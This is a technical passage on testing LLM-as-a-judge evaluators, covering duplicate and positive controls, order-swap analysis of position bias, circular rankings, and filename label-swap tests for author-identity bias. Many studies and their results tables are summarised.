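Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used a smaller control. He gave five judges 50 duplicates each, with questions on mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and instruction following. The judges were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, and the experiments ran between April and June 2025. Soumik measured position bias as the share of verdicts for the first slot minus the share for the second:

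$$b = P(A) - P(B)$$

The result was at most 0.04 for every judge, a net difference of two verdicts in 50. Soumik calls this negligible and suggests that instruction tuning has improved since earlier studies.

A test with 50 duplicate pairs gives fairly weak evidence that a judge treats identical answers equally. Even a judge that tied on all 50 could have a false-preference rate of up to 5.8%, at one-sided 95% confidence. Subtracting the number of picks for one slot from the number for the other can also hide failures, because a judge that picked each slot ten times would score zero despite 20 false preferences. An evaluator should therefore report the number of ties along with the difference between the slots.

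### Ordinary text and empty answers

An evaluation may also contain identical pairs of blank answers if a model crashes or returns nothing. Comparing two blanks mostly tests how the pipeline handles missing text, which Usami and colleagues found can differ completely from how the judge handles ordinary answers.

Usami and colleagues tested three small open models on duplicates that contained ordinary text, no text or only whitespace, with 40 calls per model for each type. All three models declared a tie in all 40 calls with ordinary text, but Llama-3.1-8B named a winner in all 80 calls with empty or whitespace-only text. Combining the three groups gives Llama a false-preference rate of 80 out of 120, or 67%. Usami and colleagues reported this combined figure in the first version of their paper, in June 2026, and separated the groups in a later revision.

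Both results are weaker than the counts suggest because the calls repeated prompts. The 80 blank calls used only two prompts, one with empty text and one with whitespace. The researchers also sent each ordinary duplicate twice, so those 40 calls included at most 20 different requests, and 20 clean duplicates only limit the rate to 13.9%. Still, the gap between 0 out of 40 and 80 out of 80 is large enough to justify keeping blanks out of the main count. If the pipeline rejects blank answers before they reach the judge, the blank result doesn't affect the evaluation.

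### Adding pairs with a known better answer

A judge that calls every comparison a tie would pass all of these tests, so the evaluator also needs a positive control. Usami and colleagues built one from the same answers they used for their duplicates. They took 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that labels one answer to each question as preferred. They drew 17 questions from each of six groups, including mathematics, safety and precise instruction following. The judge compared the preferred answer with a copy of itself and, in separate calls, with a rejected answer of similar length.

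Each judge worked with two prompts. Under the neutral prompt, it had to pick the better response or declare a tie if the two were substantially equivalent. Under the strict prompt, it could pick a winner only for a "material quality advantage" and had to declare a tie if the evidence was insufficient. To pass, a judge needed an upper bound below 5% on its rate of false preferences between duplicates and a lower bound of at least 75% on its rate of picking the preferred answer, with ties counted as misses. The lower bound was calculated by resampling the questions 20,000 times.

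They first tested Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.6-35B, and later repeated the test on the same questions with Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b.

| Judge | Prompt | False preferences on duplicates | Upper bound | Preferred answer chosen | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0/102 | 2.9% | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0/102 | 2.9% | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0/102 | 2.9% | 87.3% | 83.3% |
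| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0/102 | 2.9% | 79.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0/102 | 2.9% | 90.7% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0/102 | 2.9% | 89.7% | 85.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2/102 | 6.0% | 89.2% | 85.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0/102 | 2.9% | 86.8% | 82.4% |

The duplicates in the first four rows do not distinguish between the prompts, but the positive control does, since both judges fell short of the 75% limit with the strict prompt. Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a percentage point, so it would be unfair to call that judge useless, but Qwen2.5-32B lost much of its ability to pick the better answer.

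Most of that loss came from extra ties. Qwen2.5-32B returned one tie in 204 comparisons with the neutral prompt and 67 with the strict one, while its wrong choices fell from 35 to 16. When it picked a winner, it was right 88% of the time with the strict prompt, compared with 83% with the neutral one. A developer who mainly wants to avoid false claims of superiority might prefer the strict prompt, but it would be a poor choice for a system that has to pick one answer every time.

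The strict prompt reduced the newer judges' performance very little, so its effect depends on the model. With the neutral prompt, gpt-oss-120b did well on the positive control but failed on too many duplicates to be certified, which is the reverse of the early strict results. Both tests are needed because a judge can pass one and fail the other.

A positive control also has to be difficult enough. In a separate experiment, Usami and colleagues set five requirements for each task and wrote answers that met from none to all five, so an answer that met three was better by construction than one that met two. When the answers differed by all five requirements, three older judges picked the better one every time. When they differed by only one, Llama-3.1-8B was right just 61% of the time. The strict prompt reduced Qwen2.5-32B's success on these close pairs from 94% to 50%, and the misses were again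 ties.

Larger commercial models show the same pattern. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested prompts that tell the judge to ignore citation formatting and other aspects of presentation. Its positive control had 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the supporting evidence. Both human annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. The table shows how often the judges called these pairs a tie.

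| Judge | Plain prompt | Prompt that puts correctness first | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 1% | 98% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 28.5% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.5% | 21% | 85% |

The last column is less surprising than it looks, because the strictest prompt tells the judge to declare a tie when two correct answers differ only in supporting detail. The middle column is more informative, because Claude and DeepSeek still tied on more than a fifth of the pairs even though that prompt explicitly allows the judge to break ties by how complete the support is.

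Duplicates could not have revealed this loss, because a prompt that encourages ties makes the duplicate test easier to pass. A positive control with obviously wrong answers probably would not have revealed it either, since Zhao and colleagues report that accuracy on such pairs mostly stayed high under the stricter prompts. The pairs in a positive control should therefore be about as hard to tell apart as those in the main comparison.

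An average can also hide a weakness on one type of question. Usami and colleagues tested another judge, Qwen3.5-35B, on 485 further RewardBench 2 questions. It declared a tie on all 485 duplicates with both prompts, which limits its false-preference rate to 0.6%. It also passed the positive control, picking the preferred answer in 86% of comparisons with the neutral prompt and 80% with the strict one. But on precise instruction following, it was right in only 91 of 154 comparisons (59%) with the neutral prompt and 58 of 154 (38%) with the strict one.

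On all other questions combined, the strict prompt succeeded 88% of the time. The researchers did not plan a separate test for each type of question, so the 38% is a warning rather than a firm estimate. Still, a developer whose 400 questions mostly test instruction following should not rely on this judge's overall pass.

### Why two copies are an easy test

The main limit of the exact-duplicate control is that a judge can see that the two answers match word for word and declare a tie without assessing either of them. When two answers differ but are equally good, the judge has to weigh their strengths and weaknesses, and their position, length or formatting can influence the result.

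A bias can also be too small to show up on duplicates. Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever the difference it perceives between two answers is smaller than some tolerance $\tau$:

$$|(q_1 - q_2) + b + \varepsilon| < \tau$$

As before, $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the qualities of the two answers, $b$ is the advantage of the first slot and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Two copies have equal quality, so $q_1$ and $q_2$ cancel and the judge ties whenever $|b + \varepsilon|$ is below the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1 point, a first-slot advantage of 0.6 points and almost no noise, the judge will tie on every duplicate.

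The same judge favors the first answer when the two differ. The first answer wins if it is more than 0.4 points better, but the second must be more than 1.6 points better to win. Suppose each model's answer is one point better on half of the questions. The model always shown first will win its half and tie the rest, for a win rate of 75% if a tie counts as half a win. A judge forced to choose can't declare a tie, so under these assumptions identical answers would reveal the advantage of being first.

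Zhao and colleagues found that current judges treat two copies of an answer very differently from two different but equal answers. When both answers were the same plain text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared a tie in all 1,200 comparisons and DeepSeek V4-Flash did so in all 400. These totals count both orders, but swapping two copies produces the same request, so at most half of the requests were distinct. Even so, the upper bounds on how often each judge picks a winner would be well below 5%.

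The researchers then added source titles, sentence numbers and similar citation marks to one of the answers without changing its substance. With an ordinary prompt, Claude chose the version with citations in 50.9% of comparisons and DeepSeek in 47.2%. Both chose the plain version in less than 0.5% and declared a tie in the rest. A developer who tested these judges only with duplicates would have found no bias.

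Older and smaller judges have similar gaps. Llama-3.1-8B declared a tie on every ordinary duplicate but picked a winner in every comparison of differently worded answers that met the same requirements. The padding test by Zheng and colleagues showed a similar gap in two of its three judges.

The order of two different answers can affect a judge's verdict even when order has no visible effect on identical ones. Soumik had the same five judges compare 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts disagreed. Counting these disagreements as ties raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's ties from 12 to 54 and GPT-4o's from 14 to 83, although neither judge had shown a position bias above 0.04 on duplicates. Usami and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-32B with the strict prompt picked the preferred answer 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other, even though it had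 scored perfectly on duplicates. They could not rule out that changes in the serving system contributed to that difference.

A failed duplicate test is much more informative than a passed one. Recognising two copies as equal is the easiest case for a judge, so a failure indicates a serious problem, while a pass is only weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

### Programs that differ but do the same thing

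A harder test would use answers that differ in wording but are known to be equal in quality. Such pairs are hard to find in ordinary prose. Usami and colleagues excluded 51 pairs of acceptable but different RewardBench answers from their results because nobody had independently checked that the answers were equally good.

They used computer programs instead, because a computer can check whether two programs give the same results. They wrote 96 small programming tasks from eight templates and gave each task a limited set of possible inputs. Every task came with a reference program, a differently written program that did the same thing, and a faulty program. They ran all three on every allowed input, 51,960 in total. The two correct programs always agreed, and the faulty one was wrong at least once in each task.

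Three judges (Qwen3.8, gpt-oss-120b and Nemotron-3-Super) then compared the reference program with a copy of itself, with the equivalent program and with the faulty one. They used a neutral and a strict prompt, and saw the pairs of different programs in both orders. No judge preferred one copy over the other in any of the 96 duplicate pairs with either prompt, which gives an upper bound of 3.1% on the false-preference rate in each case. They also called all 96 pairs of equivalent programs ties, in both orders. The comparisons with the faulty program show that the judges did not call every pair a tie. Gpt-oss-120b picked the correct program every time, Qwen3.8 did so in at least 95% of comparisons, and Nemotron also met the 75% minimum.

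So judges can recognise equal quality in answers that are not copies, at least when quality has a precise definition. The programs were simple, and the judges were prompted to compare correctness and ignore style, length and efficiency. An essay can't be tested by running it on every input, as a program can, so these results are probably weak evidence of how the same judges would treat two equally good essays.

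Gpt-oss-120b also performed differently in the two studies, failing on two of 102 text duplicates and none of 96 program duplicates. A difference this small could easily be chance, and because the tasks and the prompts both changed, the results can't show which was responsible.

In a follow-up with 32 of these programming tasks, Usami and colleagues added a third program to some of the requests and told the judge to compare only the first two. Gpt-oss-120b's results did not change. With the neutral prompt, though, Qwen3.8 called equivalent programs a tie 86% of the time, down from 100%, and correctly rejected faulty programs 98% of the time, up from 92%. The experiment was small and exploratory, but it is a good reason to repeat the duplicates and the positive control whenever the judge prompt changes, even if the change looks harmless.

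## Swapping the order of two different answers

An order swap tests for position bias with two different answers. The evaluator sends the same pair to the judge twice, once with X's answer first and once with Y's answer first. A consistent judge picks the same answer both times or declares a tie both times. The evaluator does not need to know which answer is better, so the test works on the pairs from the main comparison.

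### Four possible outcomes

If the judge can choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie, two requests can produce nine combinations of verdicts. They fall into four groups:

- The same answer wins twice.
- The same slot wins twice, so the winning answer changes with the order.
- One order produces a winner and the other a tie.
- Both orders produce a tie.

Suppose a judge compares ten pairs of equally good answers in both orders.

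| Pair | Winner with X first | Winner with Y first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | X | Same answer twice |
| 2 | X | X | Same answer twice |
| 3 | Y | Y | Same answer twice |
| 4 | X | Y | Same slot twice (first) |
| 5 | X | Y | Same slot twice (first) |
| 6 | X | Y | Same slot twice (first) |
| 7 | Y | X | Same slot twice (second) |
| 8 | X | Tie | One order ties |
| 9 | Tie | Y | One order ties |
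| 10 | Tie | Tie | Both tie |

The judge named a winner in 16 of the 20 calls, a false-preference rate of 80%. Usami and colleagues split this rate into three parts:

$$\text{rate} = P(\text{same answer twice}) + P(\text{same slot twice}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(\text{one order ties})$$

The last term is halved because the judge names a winner in only one of the two calls. For the ten pairs, the sum is $0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.8$.

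Very different judges can have the same rate. Two judges might each reach 80% on ten pairs by tying on two and deciding the other eight, where one picks the same answer in both orders and the other picks whichever answer comes first. If models X and Y each appear first half the time, the second judge's errors help X as often as Y. The first judge's errors don't depend on the order, so if it is biased toward X's style, they will help X in any arrangement.

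### Sixty pairs that met the same requirements

Usami and colleagues applied this decomposition to 60 pairs of differently worded answers. The two answers in each pair met the same requirements on a checklist, and three judges compared them in both orders at temperature 0.

| Judge | Same answer twice | Same slot twice | One order ties | Both tie | False-preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
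| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 | 25.8% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same rate, but Llama's verdicts depended almost entirely on position, while Qwen2.5-14B chose the same answer in both orders for nearly half of the pairs.

Those 27 stable preferences could come from wording bias or from a real difference in quality that the checklist did not cover, since nobody independently confirmed that the answers were equal. The same-slot verdicts do not have this ambiguity, because moving an answer to the other slot does not change its quality.

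Qwen2.5-32B declared a tie in both orders on 34 of the 60 pairs. On 21 of the other 26, it named a winner in one order and declared a tie in the other. A small slot advantage can produce this pattern if the judge has a tie tolerance like the one described earlier. With a tolerance of 1 point and a first-slot advantage of 0.6, an answer that is better by 0.5 wins when it comes first and ties when it comes second. The strict prompt reduced this judge's false-preference rate to zero, but it also made the judge miss half of the small real differences.

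These results are exploratory. The 60 pairs came from only ten tasks, so they contain less independent evidence than the count suggests.

### Telling position bias from noise

A judge can change its verdict after a swap without having any position bias. If it must name a winner and picks one at random on every call, the same answer will win twice on half of the pairs. On the other half the verdict will reverse, with the first slot winning twice on a quarter of all pairs and the second slot on a quarter. To separate bias from noise, the evaluator also has to repeat each order with the same prompt.

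Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) swapped the order of two different answers in a study that shares its main title, *Judging the Judges*, with Soumik's paper. They collected over 150,000 judgments from 15 judges on MT-Bench and DevBench, a benchmark of software development tasks, and described each judge with three measures.

**Repetition stability** is the average share of verdicts that match the most common one when the judge receives the same request several times. It equals one minus the flip rate as Yagubyan defines it.

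**Position consistency** is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders.

**Preference fairness** describes the direction of the inconsistent verdicts. If $p$ is the share of all pairs in which they favour the first slot and $r$ the share in which they favour the second, the score before rescaling is

$$r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p} = r - p$$

The formula for the fairness score reduces to the share of pairs on which the judge favours the second slot minus the share on which it favours the first. The score runs from −1, where the first slot always wins, to 1, where the second always wins. A judge that is consistent on 80 of 100 pairs, favours the first slot on 15 and favours the second on 5 has a consistency of 0.80 and a fairness score of −0.10. If it favoured each slot on 10 pairs, its fairness score would be 0, the ideal value, despite the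 same number of reversals, so evaluators should report both measures.

Most of the judges date from 2024 or earlier, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest.

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
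| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Noise can't explain these reversals, because GPT-4o gave almost the same verdicts every time it saw the same MT-Bench request but was inconsistent on 24% of pairs when the order changed. The direction of the bias also depended on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured neither position on MT-Bench but clearly favoured the second on DevBench, so a bias measured on one set of questions may not apply to another.

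A high consistency score can also come from a broken evaluation. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.92 on DevBench, but 96% of its judgments there failed, for example because the output had the wrong format. Shi and colleagues treat that score as invalid.

Even a repeatable preference for the first answer may come from its label rather than its position. Most prompts label the first answer "Assistant A", and swapping the answers leaves the labels in place. Zheng and colleagues changed the assistants' names in their prompt and found that Claude-v1 also favoured the name "Assistant A". To separate the two effects, an evaluator has to vary the labels independently of the order.

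Noise and position still matter to different degrees in newer judges. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt wording and answer order in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, repeated every combination, and estimated how much each source contributed to disagreement between verdicts. Call-to-call noise accounted for 76.3% of the disagreement for Qwen3.6 and 88.5% for GPT-OSS. Answer order was the largest estimated source for Gemma 3 27B and Claude Haiku 4.5. Repeating calls and taking a majority vote would therefore help Qwen3.6 and GPT-OSS much more than the other two judges.

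### Why close pairs are the hardest

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the two answers differed more in quality, while the length of the answers and prompts had little effect. This matters because developers usually run careful evaluations when two models are close in quality.

Part of the relationship between consistency and the quality gap arises because the study calculated the gap from the judge's own win rates and counted each inconsistent pair as a tie. If a judge is inconsistent on half of the pairs, no model can have a win rate above 75% ($0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5$), so the measured gap cannot exceed 25 points. Low consistency therefore limits the measured gap, whatever the real quality of the answers.

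Other evidence still supports the finding. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) took its quality gaps from an existing leaderboard. In three of its four groups of models, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo were most consistent when they compared the strongest model with the weakest. The exception was the group in which all three models were close in quality.

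### Do current judges still have position bias?

Soumik calls position bias negligible based only on tests with identical answers, which is misleading for ordinary comparisons. His judges reversed verdicts on MT-Bench when two different answers swapped places, a tendency he separately calls "position sensitivity".

The revised version of *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, 2026) withdraws an earlier finding of strong position bias. The original version, from April 2026, reported that eight of nine judges answered "A" on every pair in two tasks. The correct answer always came first in those pairs, so a perfect judge would also have answered "A" every time. Soumik had cited the result as consistent with his own observations, but it should no longer count as evidence of position bias.

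In the revised study, 25 judges see every pair in both orders. A judge that always answers "A" gets 50% right instead of 100%. The median share of "A" verdicts was 51.8% when judges chose the more relevant of two passages and 50.4% when they chose the better of two responses. No judge answered "A" more than 60% of the time. The lowest share, 4.5%, came from a Claude Sonnet run in which 43% of replies were malformed, so it is weak evidence of position bias.

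A share near 50% rules out a strong overall preference for one slot, but it does not show how often verdicts reverse. For a judge that must choose, the share of "A" verdicts is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{p - r}{2}$$

where $p$ and $r$ are again the shares of pairs in which the first or second slot wins twice. A judge that reversed on 60% of pairs, half in each direction, would still answer "A" exactly half the time.

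A judge's accuracy limits how often the same slot can win in both orders. The judge is right in only one of the two orders when this happens, so a judge with accuracy $a$ can do it on at most $2(1-a)$ of the pairs. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most accurate judge on passage relevance, was right 89.9% of the time, so the same slot won twice on at most about 20% of its pairs. The limit is much looser for less accurate judges.

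*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency on 1,120 pairs of different answers and found rates of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 76.2% for Llama3-8B. These are small or inexpensive models, so the figures probably overstate the problem for the strongest judges. The figures also include verdicts that changed because of noise.

Feng and colleagues give the clearest evidence of position bias in a newer judge. They collected four votes for each pair by using two prompt wordings, each with the answers in both orders. If the judge always picks the first slot, each answer gets two votes and the pair is scored as a tie, even though the judge never declared one.

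Qwen3.6-27B judged 40 pairs from LLMBar and JudgeBench, two benchmarks in which one answer is known to be better. Two-two ties made up 19.1% of its votes at temperature 1 and 38.8% at temperature 0. In five sets of experiments at temperature 0, Qwen produced 929 such ties, and in 905 of them all four calls chose whichever answer came first.

Lowering the temperature reduces noise, so it can turn a mild preference for the first slot into a fixed one. Ties rose by an average of 36.8 percentage points on pairs where Qwen had no strong preference at temperature 1, but by only 0.7 points where it had clearly preferred the correct answer. When the researchers added a prompt clause favouring the second position, the ties moved towards that slot, which supports position as the cause. An earlier intervention had not met the criterion they set for it.

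Gemma 4 31B had far fewer of these ties, 6.9% at temperature 1 and 7.8% at temperature 0. Position bias is not negligible in some current judges, so evaluators have to test the judge they use.

### Random order or both orders

Putting each model's answer first on a random half of the questions makes position bias cancel out on average. This needs only one call per question, but the individual verdicts remain unreliable.

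Judging every pair in both orders and averaging the results costs twice as much. X gets a full win if it wins twice, half a win if the same slot wins twice, and nothing if it loses twice. Suppose that the judge must choose, has no noise, and lets the same slot win twice on a share $s$ of the pairs. If X and Y are equally good, the variance of X's win rate over $n$ questions is

$$\frac{0.25}{n} \text{ with random order} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.25\,(1-s)}{n} \text{ with both orders}$$

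With 400 questions and $s = 0.25$, judging both orders lowers the standard error from 2.5 percentage points to about 2.2. If the developer could write 400 more questions and judge each of the 800 once in random order, the standard error would fall to about 1.8 with the same number of calls. Under these assumptions, judging both orders is the better use of a fixed number of calls only when the same slot wins twice on more than half of the pairs.

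Judging in both orders is still worthwhile when questions are scarce. It also lets the evaluator count reversals, which isn't possible with a single random order. As a compromise, the evaluator can use random order for the main run and judge a sample of about 100 pairs in both orders.

The evaluator can also include position in the statistical model that turns verdicts into a ranking. *OSCAR* (2026) does this with a separate position effect for each judge. In one worked calculation, a judge's true sensitivity to quality is 1, but a model that omits position estimates it as 0.528. Including the position effect restores the correct value.

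### Declaring a tie when the verdicts disagree

Many evaluators run the judge on both orders and record a tie if the verdicts disagree. When the judge must pick a winner, this gives the same overall win rate as averaging the two verdicts, if each tie counts as half a win. The two methods differ slightly when the judge can declare ties. A win in one order and a tie in the other counts as 0.75 of a win under averaging but 0.5 under the tie rule.

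The tie rule can be a drawback when individual verdicts matter. Soumik compared it with single-order judging on 400 MT-Bench pairs and 200 LLMBar pairs. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially attractive. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the benchmark's label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, tie rule | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, tie rule |
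|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

The rule helped a little on MT-Bench, but none of the gains remained significant after correction for multiple tests. On LLMBar, it lowered every judge's accuracy, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama remained significant after correction.

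The difference comes from how the benchmarks treat ties. Some MT-Bench pairs have a tie as the human label, so turning a disagreement into a tie can make the verdict correct. Every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a tie is always wrong. When a judge reverses its verdict on such a pair, one of the two verdicts must be correct, but the rule replaces both with a tie. If single-order judging gets half of the reversed pairs right, GPT-4o's loss of 11 percentage points implies that its verdicts disagreed on about 22% of the pairs.

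These losses come largely from how ties are scored, not from position bias making the judges more accurate. On a reversed pair, the judge's verdict was no better than a coin toss between the two answers, but the tie rule counts it as a complete failure. Giving each tie half credit would remove most of the loss, although a tie still doesn't help a system that has to choose one answer.

Feng and colleagues show how much the treatment of ties can affect a conclusion. When they lowered Qwen's temperature from 1 to 0 and counted two-two ties as failures to decide, its accuracy fell by 1.9 percentage points. When they broke the same ties with a coin toss, accuracy rose by 8.0 points. Neither change was clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them was (95% interval 1.7 to 18.0).

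Abstaining has some value if a wrong decision would be very harmful. With the rule that leaves ties undecided, the lower temperature reduced wrong decisions by 12.8 percentage points and increased abstentions by 14.7. On these estimates, lowering the temperature is worthwhile if an abstention is less than about 87% as harmful as a wrong decision, but the statistical evidence is firm only if it is less than about 17% as harmful.

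Reducing the number of reversals is better than arguing over how to count them. Soumik combined the tie rule with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and scores on several criteria. Claude Sonnet 4's ties on MT-Bench fell from 32.8% to 12.5%, and its agreement with human votes rose to 69.5%. On LLMBar, Claude did best with step-by-step reasoning and the answers shown in a single order, which raised its accuracy from 74% to 87%.

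Prompt changes can also make position bias worse. In an exploratory experiment by Feng and colleagues, Qwen's estimated order effect was 0.098 with paraphrased instructions and 0.167 with prompts that included examples. Two-two ties also rose, from 27.9% to 36.9%. An evaluator should therefore repeat the order swap after changing the prompt.

### Circular rankings

Position bias can also produce contradictory preferences. Suppose a judge always picks the first of two equally good answers. If A comes before B, B before C and C before A, the judge will pick A over B, B over C and C over A. These preferences are called non-transitive, and no ranking can satisfy all three.

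Xu and colleagues looked for these contradictions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline model. They used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now old, as judges and averaged the results from the two orders. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of instructions when the three models were far apart and 8.5% when they were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in every group, and position bias affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of instructions.

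Averaging the judge's preferences over both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitive cases by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order. It slightly increased them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, probably because averaging left many of that judge's preferences near 50%, where a tiny difference can decide which answer wins.

Position bias caused only some of the circular preferences. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some on instructions where all three of its preferences stayed the same after the answers were swapped. A judge might value accuracy most in one comparison and clarity in another, so it could contradict itself even without position bias.

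These contradictions make a ranking depend on the choice of baseline. When Xu and colleagues used each of 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout. Pairing every model with every other removes the need for a baseline but requires many more comparisons. With an adjustment for answer length, this method modestly raised the rank correlation with human preferences in Chatbot Arena, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

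## Changing the author's name on an unchanged text

An evaluator can test for identity bias with a label-swap control, in which the judge scores the same text several times under different authors' names.

### How to run a label-swap control

The developer comparing models X and Y could run the control as follows.

1. Draw a sample of real answers from both models. Many different texts are better than many repeats of a few, because a label can help one text and harm another.
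2. Give each text the labels that the judge might see in the main evaluation, such as "written by X" and "written by Y", plus a neutral label that names nobody. Without the neutral label, a gap between the two names could mean that one raises the score or that the other lowers it.
3. Send every labelled copy in a separate conversation. A judge that sees two copies together may notice that they match and score them equally.
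4. Shuffle the calls, as with exact duplicates.
5. Repeat each combination of text and label to average out the noise.
6. Compare the scores within each text, and report the differences for single texts as well as the average.

### Six filenames for the same document

Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used this design to test whether a document's filename changes its score. He used four texts of his own that he had never put online: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, an exam answer on the economic model of Cournot competition, and part of an unfinished book. He chose texts that were not very good so that the scores had room to rise.

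Each text appeared under six filenames. One was "Document", and the others added "from Sergey", "from Chen", "from ChatGPT", "from Claude" or "from Gemini". Three current models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored the quality of the writing from 0 to 10 and returned only the number.

A pilot with a different model suggested that detecting a 0.1-point difference between two labels with 90% power would take about 600 scores per label. Popov therefore repeated each combination of judge, text and filename 152 times, in random order and in separate conversations, which produced 10,944 scores.

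Popov's first registered comparison set the three LLM labels against the average of the neutral filename and Sergey's. The LLM labels changed the score by −0.09 points with GPT, +0.12 with Claude and −0.20 with Gemini. All three differences were statistically significant, but Claude's is easy to misread. Combining his estimates gives the effect of each label relative to the neutral filename.

| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own family | Rival families |
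|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.25 | +0.20 | +0.18 | +0.28 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +0.09 | +0.03 | −0.13 | −0.18 |

Claude scored the same text higher with any author's name than without one. Its average for the LLM labels was almost the same as for Sergey, so the +0.12 comes from low scores for the neutral filename, not from a preference for LLM authors over human ones. The table also shows no consistent favouritism towards the judge's own family. Only Gemini scored its own label above its rivals', by 0.05 points.

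These shifts are only 1% to 2% of the ten-point scale, but all the scores fell between 2.5 and 6.8, which is less than half of that scale. Claude gave a score of 3.5, 4.5 or 5.8 in 76% of its replies, so an average shift of 0.12 means that some replies changed from one of these scores to another.

### Opposite effects on different documents

The effects on some single documents are much larger than the averages. The table shows how much higher two of the judges scored a document under Chen's name than under Sergey's, and how much higher Claude scored a document under its own family's label than under its rivals' labels.

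| Document | GPT: Chen minus Sergey | Gemini: Chen minus Sergey | Claude: own label minus rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.07 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Book | −0.08 | −0.35 | −0.56 |
| Chess | −0.01 | +0.01 | −0.49 |
| Exam answer | +0.03 | +0.24 | +0.75 |
| Average | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

With Gemini as the judge, Chen's name lowered the book's score by 0.35 points and raised the exam answer's by 0.24. The standard errors are only 0.03 and 0.04, so noise can't explain these effects. The name matters quite a lot for two of the four texts, but an evaluator who reported only the average effect of −0.05 would conclude that it hardly matters.

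The same variation makes Gemini's average uncertain for documents beyond these four. Popov's 95% interval for the average runs from −0.09 to −0.02, but it applies only to the four documents tested. Treating them as a sample of all the documents Gemini might judge widens the interval to about −0.44 to +0.34. Thousands more scores for the same four texts would not narrow the wider interval much.

Popov divides the effect of a label into a persistent part, which is the same for every document, and a document-specific part. If $p$ is the persistent part and $u$ the document-specific part, the persistent share of the label bias is

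$$\frac{\text{Var}(p)}{\text{Var}(p) + \text{Var}(u)}$$

For Claude, the persistent part had a standard deviation of 0.11 points and the document-specific part 0.22, which gives a share of about 20%.

Four documents are too few for a reliable estimate, so Popov ran a second study with more texts and fewer repeats. Models from the three families each wrote one text for each of 30 briefs, which ranged from academic explanations to travel reports. The same three judges then scored the 90 texts under eight filenames, 12 times each, giving 25,920 scores. The new filenames were "from Catherine" and a version number. The table shows the persistent share in both studies, with 95% intervals.

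| Judge | 4 human texts | 90 LLM-written texts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57% (51–95%) | 64% (59–70%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19% (10–88%) | 18% (13–26%) |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 62% (53–92%) | 63% (58–69%) |

The estimates barely changed, so the pattern is not peculiar to Popov's own writing. He concludes that the document-specific part is often stronger, which by this measure is true only for Claude. For the other two judges, more than half of the label bias is the same from document to document.

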